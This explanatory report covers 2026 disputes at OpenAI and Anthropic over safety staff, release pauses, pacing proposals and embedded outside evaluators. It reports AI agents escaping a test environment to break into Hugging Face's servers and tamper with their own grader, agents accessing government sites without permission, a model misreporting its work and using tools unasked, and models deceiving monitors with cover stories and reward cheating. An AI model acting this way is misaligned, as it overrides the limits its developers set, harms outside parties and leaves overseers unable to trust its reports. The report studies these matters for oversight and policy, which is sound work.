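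### Korbak, Wang and Balesni at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who had worked on ways to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour by its models. Tomek Korbak studied *chain-of-thought monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He had helped to find out why monitorability had fallen in models of Astra's class. Mikita Balesni worked on the same subject and was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Jasmine Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

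Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. METR published its report in late August. On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported on a secret technique behind Astra and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor.

OpenAI first explained the dismissals on 1 October, when they became public. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not say what information it meant or who had received it.

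The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and said its article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. Their explanations otherwise differ, because OpenAI had apparently given them different reasons.

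Korbak said OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still writing its rules, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

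Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, his work with other companies could not succeed without such contact. Board members and senior executives knew about it, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, so her case had little to do with outsiders. She answered that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

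In its response the next day, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026). Forlini noted that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. This is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him.

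The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The letter accepts that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. It disputes whether this broke the rules as people at OpenAI understood them at the time. An employee could break a written policy by doing something managers had long tolerated. In that case, the important question would be why the company started to enforce the policy, and why it dismissed the employee instead of giving a warning.

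OpenAI's further allegation, if true, could completely change this assessment. The researchers had heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but they wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they could not answer it. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish its findings, and publishing them could spread the information it wanted to protect. The board's committee could still privately compare those findings with the researchers' account.

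The researchers made three requests of OpenAI in their letter. The first was to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. The second was not to adopt designs that make models harder to monitor while the company relies on monitoring for safety. The third was to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

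OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it agreed that preserving monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment. It answered the third request more generally, saying that it encourages critical debate about safety and does not fire people for raising concerns. Constantin reported that the 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman at the end of October also asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed.

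### The chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals were "chilling" the people who remained. A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid saying or doing something permitted because they fear punishment. Staff at OpenAI can be affected in this way even if they do not believe the company retaliated, as long as they are unsure which contacts with outsiders are safe. If a researcher cannot tell whether sending METR a test result is part of the job or grounds for dismissal, the cautious choice is to send less.

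Even a justified dismissal can discourage useful work if the company does not explain it. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing examples of what staff may share, with whom, and whose approval they need, without revealing anything about the three individuals. The letter's third request would therefore be worth granting even if OpenAI is right about everything else.

Evidence for the effect is limited so far. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in the matter and had already left when they described their colleagues' fear. Huo reported that OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing anyone for being outspoken. Fear is also hard to observe, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter so.

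Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. The same year, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not earlier sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

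The similarity between the 2024 and 2026 disputes can support either side. OpenAI may use its confidentiality rules against inconvenient researchers. Or, because safety researchers learn a great deal from talking to people at other organisations, they may be more likely than other staff to break such rules. In either case, clearer rules after the first dispute might have prevented the second.

### Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic

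Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X in early September 2026, after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no rival would behave as well. An internal complaint about a particular model could not have addressed this second objection, because it concerned the company's whole strategy. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly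 carrying on with their work.

Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Their statements confirm Coxon's description of what people inside the company believe, but they are weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, because nobody has a tested method for calculating such a probability. Still, the view is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

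*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment. The company had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Some sceptics see such warnings as advertising because they make the product sound powerful. Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt, and he may have given up a good deal of money by resigning while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

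Jacob Coxon's warning quickly reached politicians. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said Congress should act "with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the letter with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon was due to testify to New York's city council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who was considering a package of AI bills.

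Most resignations get far less attention. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and the pressure to set aside what matters most. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew doubted that employees who cite vague existential concerns when they leave would slow anyone down. Hitzig's objection was more specific. She predicted that advertising income would give OpenAI a strong incentive to break its promises to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Outsiders can check that prediction, and it remains useful even though she can no longer see inside the company.

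### What a disputed dismissal can prove

| Case | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | She set conditions for staying | Whether she resigned, and whether the paper got a normal review | The paper appeared; Google changed its procedures for departures |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | She objected to Gebru's treatment | Why Google dismissed her | Google reorganised its responsible AI work |
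| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | He published internal conversations | Whether LaMDA was sentient, and whether publishing them was wrong | Google used LaMDA in Bard |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | She opposed the erotica feature | Whether she discriminated against a colleague | OpenAI reportedly shelved the feature |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Two had extensive outside contacts; one opened an executive's email | Whether this broke the rules, and whether it was the real reason | OpenAI said it would still contract outside assessors |
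| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | He left by choice | Whether the leading developers are acting responsibly | Members of Congress called for new laws |

A recent objection is weak evidence that a safety or ethics employee was dismissed in retaliation, because objecting is part of their work. Suppose that nine in ten of a company's safety researchers raised a concern in the past year. If the company dismissed safety researchers at random, about nine in ten of those dismissed would have raised a concern.

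Proof that the employee broke a rule does not settle the matter either. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for a broken rule, and if its confidentiality policies were strict, it would probably find one. The company's treatment of other people who did the same thing is better evidence. In Gebru's case, Le Roux's account of how Google had reviewed his papers provides some evidence of this kind. For Korbak and Balesni, the equivalent would be records of what other OpenAI staff shared with METR and whether anyone objected. It would also help to know whether the company began its investigation before or after the employee became inconvenient, and whether it gave a written reason at the time.

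A manager who fires an employee over a leak may be sincerely angry about it and also relieved to lose a persistent critic, and may not know which feeling led to the firing. California's burden-of-proof rule for whistleblower cases allows for such mixed motives.

On the public evidence, Google's case is strongest against Lemoine. Its case against Gebru is weaker, because it used an unusual review and then treated a conditional offer to leave as a resignation. There is too little evidence about Mitchell and Beiermeister to support a firm view. OpenAI has made the more serious allegation against its three researchers but published less to support it. It is therefore reasonable to withhold judgement on their conduct while still criticising how OpenAI explained the decision.

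Whether an employee is right about a product doesn't depend on whether they are right about the company's motive. OpenAI's advisers independently supported Beiermeister's view of the erotica feature, whatever happened between her and her colleague. Lemoine's evidence about LaMDA would have been poor even if Google had dismissed him purely to silence him.

### Objections that never become news

These cases are famous partly because they went badly. If a tester reports a fault and the team fixes it before launch, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. The public learned that testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update only because the update failed and OpenAI explained why. A list of known cases therefore makes conflict look more common than it is, and gives little idea of how often managers listen.

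Most employees who speak publicly about AI risk do not seem to lose their jobs over it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier petition, and OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its August statement on Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns on AI policy. Signing a petition is safer than complaining alone, however, because a company cannot easily fire hundreds of people, and a signature reveals no confidential information.

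An employee who objects alone and in public is not always dismissed. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures from harmless requests. He reported this internally and then published an open letter, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. CNBC reported his complaint, and within days Microsoft had blocked some of the requests he had complained about. He still worked there at the time. His case suggests that Microsoft acted faster once the press was involved.

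The published cases also leave out employees who fared worse than the people in them appear to have. Some employees raise a concern once, see a colleague passed over for promotion, and do not raise another. Others leave with a settlement that stops them from discussing their concerns. Those who go public tend to have savings, a professional reputation or another job lined up, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a junior tester or a contractor. The lack of an equally famous dispute over a model at Meta is not good evidence that the company treats objectors well.

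Companies could make the record less one-sided by publishing yearly totals of the safety concerns their staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them left within a year. Small totals might identify individuals, so an outside auditor would have to check the underlying records privately. AI researchers change jobs often, so the departure rate would mean little on its own, but the auditor could compare it with the rate among colleagues in similar jobs who had raised no concern.

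## Delaying, limiting or withholding a model

Short of scrapping a model, a company that takes an employee's objection seriously can delay the launch, admit only selected users, sell a narrower product, keep the model for its own staff, or pause training. Most of these measures protect people from misuse by customers but do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Since then, the debate has shifted from release towards training, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for limits that would also bind their rivals.

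### The choices between full release and none

A delay gives staff time to fix a known fault or finish a test. It achieves little if they spend the time on something else, and they may keep using the model internally in the meantime. People the model would have helped also have to wait.

Releasing a model only to selected users reduces misuse, because the company can check who they are. It also lets defenders repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. But an approved user can still misuse the model or lose a password, and a model that takes reckless shortcuts will also do so when approved users run it. The company also decides who gets early access, so a hospital outside the group has to wait for others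 to protect it.

A narrower product offers only some of a model's abilities, or offers them for one kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber allows more security tasks than its ordinary models do, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that only vetted security companies and researchers can use it. Such products keep much of the benefit and expose fewer dangerous abilities to the public. But people sometimes get around the filters that separate permitted from forbidden uses, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

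Deploying a model only inside the company prevents almost all misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the weights. The model could still misbehave, which would be especially bad inside the company's own systems. Internal deployment also increases secrecy, since independent researchers cannot examine the model, and it gives one company sole use of a very powerful tool.

Pausing training is the only one of these measures that stops a model's abilities from growing. It does nothing about models that already exist, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.

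### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with discussions inside the companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

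The article gave two technical reasons for the fear. In reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Monitoring was also becoming less reliable, because the most advanced internal models wrote out less of their reasoning, and sources said some had produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safeguards.

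Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People at both companies also debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. In that case, outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and staff at several companies thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

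OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither spokesperson disputed that the debate was taking place.

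With that many sources, the debate is very probably real. Readers cannot infer from the number how common the fear is, because some sources worked outside the two companies and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Readers also cannot tell which sources had run the tests and which had only heard about them from a colleague. This matters most for the claim that the models may be impossible to control, which only the test records could establish. Still, the sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI treats leaks to the press as misconduct and had dismissed three safety researchers about two months earlier.

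Other evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company clearly had a stronger model than its public ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The weakest part of the account is the claim about executives' motives, which rests on employees' impressions.

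### The break-in at Hugging Face

The danger that Anthropic's spokesperson described had already caused one public incident. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. CyberInsider reported that an agent had altered material stored there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to break into the software that was grading them. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI confirmed the incident, and METR later investigated it.

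OpenAI had not released the models responsible and was using them only internally. Delaying their launch, limiting them to approved customers or restricting them to internal use would therefore have made no difference.

Amodei thinks the damage was small because the agents were not capable enough to do more. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a rival company, and his essay gives no calculation to support the forecast. But he admits that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame the attack on one careless developer.

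A company can also use a withheld model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the next model arrives sooner and may be harder to control. Amodei believes this use of AI to build AI has been the main cause of the industry's faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. A company that withheld its best model could therefore seem cautious to the public while increasing risk through its internal use.

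### From a two-week pause to a cancelled launch

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Staff reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

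Despite the slowdown, OpenAI released its next product, GPT-6 Astra, 16 days after the post. The following week, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other developers but that rivals might refuse, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Outlook Business reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also called for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments.

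Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards". This condition implies that OpenAI considered its August measures insufficient.

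On 28 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for models still in training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. Making such a case during training is harder because some of the abilities in question may not exist yet. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

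The same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised the problems during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

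Beaumont called this a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was abandoning the release and would focus on making later, more capable models safer. Either way, it is a rare public example of staff findings stopping a launch at a frontier developer. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in 2025 had only an impression to go on, and the numbers were favourable. OpenAI later made deception a possible reason to block a launch, and this time the researchers had test results for it.

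An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, similarly found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the move but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

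### Why one company may not hold back alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that their staff consider unsafe. Each can hold its model back or release it. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
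| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back but 4 by releasing, because it wins customers from B. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both companies release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

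A shared rule with a penalty can change the result. In this example, a company always gains 1 by releasing, so a guaranteed penalty of 2 would make holding back the better choice. If an inspector detects a breach only with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*, which exceeds the gain only if *p* is more than one half. A company that expects not to be caught will still release, so the agreement depends on inspection as much as on the size of the penalty.

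AI companies do sometimes hold back alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

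The table leaves out possible benefits of caution. A bad release can bring lawsuits or drive customers away, and a good reputation for safety can attract staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this second effect a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If these benefits were worth more than 1 in the table, the dilemma would disappear. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment suggests that it does not count on them being that large.

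### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposes *pacing*, or slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave, but that current models give them plenty to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

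His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

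Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In November, after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence backed measures similar to the first step, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance.

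Anthropic also began an experiment in which, after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Unlike a delayed launch, the wait restricts internal deployment, where the Hugging Face attack began. But two weeks is short, and Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared only over several weeks of ordinary use by staff.

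Amodei still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The employees who want to end training also disagree with Amodei about whether companies can build powerful AI safely. A little more time is valuable, and a complete stop would waste it, if careful work can make the next models safe, but six weeks will not help much if nobody knows how to control a model smarter than its makers.

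### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 23 November 2026, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

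According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model reading a passage of *n* words gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A better model, which gives every correct word a probability of one fifth, has a perplexity of 5.

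OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". A single number is convenient for a treaty or a law, but this score depends on the test passage, and a developer could improve it by training on that passage. It may also miss much of what makes a model dangerous, because post-training and longer computation can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That criterion is closer to the actual danger but much harder to express as a number.

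Constantin pointed out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because any fixed limit would need revising as researchers learned more, but he is largely right if the developers themselves can decide when to raise it.

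### Objections to shared limits

Critics suspect the companies' motives. A slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, and large companies can afford compliance work that would put a small one out of business. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, so it may have given up less by slowing down than it seemed. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse his company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Denis Newman-Griffis, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield who wants governments to write the rules, told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change follows.

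The cancelled launch and Anthropic's delay are some evidence of sincerity, because both companies gave something up before any rule required it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, is more skeptical of a chief executive who worries about the speed of his own company's work. But a self-interested company can still propose a good rule. Knowing whether the rule would have stopped any of the company's own models would help us judge it, but nobody can work that out for OpenAI's proposal until OpenAI specifies a limit.

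Limits can also concentrate power. If they applied only to releases, developers could keep the strongest models for their own research, trading or cyber operations while everyone else used weaker ones. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it did not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. A limit on training carries less of this risk because the developers would not have the stronger models either, but it could still protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

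Delaying or withholding a model could mean losing large benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. He accepts some delay because he thinks a catastrophe could do more harm, but this depends on estimates of both the benefits and the risk, and nobody can make either with much confidence. A company could reduce the loss by releasing narrower products, such as a drug-design tool for laboratories, while keeping the general model internal.

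The most serious practical objection is that there is no agreed verifier. Anyone can see when a company breaks a limit on releases, because the model goes on sale. But training happens in private data centres, and a company would calculate its own perplexity score unless someone else had access to the model. If rivals cannot check on each other, each does better by carrying on, as in the table. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the companies, but so far they can enter only with a company's permission.

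## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host such evaluators. By mid-November Anthropic had let in a team from METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. In its reviews, METR has already added caveats to several of Anthropic's claims about risk. But the companies decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them, and they can remove evidence from the published reports.

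### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, after training had ended, and have tested it much as a customer would use it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is not enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons.

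Some of the most serious dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model could start running inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, and a test just before launch would come too late to prevent either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so Apollo Research concludes that testing final versions could not have caught the problem.

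The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. If two companies used equally well-behaved models but only one would notice if its model misbehaved, a tester who saw only the models would rate both companies the same.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether it would behave as well in ordinary use. With records of the model's work for the company's own staff, the evaluator can compare its behaviour there with the test results.

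Access to checkpoints also lets evaluators study how a model's behavior changed during training. Suppose an early checkpoint cheats on 2% of its coding tasks and a later one cheats on 20%. An evaluator who has both can look for what changed in training between them. An evaluator who has only the finished model may find that it rarely cheats in tests and never learn that it cheated more often earlier in training.

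Employees can explain to outside evaluators what the numbers mean. They also "tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators who can talk freely to staff may also hear objections that managers have already rejected.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September 2026, argues that working inside the company also has a security advantage, because the company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls than it can when they test from outside.

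### How to design an assessment

GovAI identifies seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle. They concern scope (which risks and systems the evaluators examine), information gathering (how they obtain evidence), duration, timing, the terms of engagement, disclosure (what they may publish) and escalation (whom they can turn to when they find something serious).

GovAI recommends that companies start now with three subjects: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and whether the models are aligned. It wants assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A visit of a few weeks can establish how monitoring worked at the time, but the company may train a more capable model the following month.

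The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside AI assessments, released an open letter three days before GovAI's paper. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
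2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact evidence only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
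4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its approval.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run or work for organisations that would do these evaluations, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in companies hosting more of them. But the conditions mostly restrict what a company can do to an evaluator, and they would exclude organisations that depend on AI companies for business. The signatories welcome the fact that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have publicly supported embedding evaluators.

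Evaluators disagree about what they should do once inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to test, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible.

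A claim such as "our monitoring is adequate" supports Cotra's point, because nobody can disprove it until the company defines "adequate". But evaluators can insist on claims that can be disproved. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on what share of the records Apollo had searched.

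### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some material relevant to the company's safety work would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to outsiders who can publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

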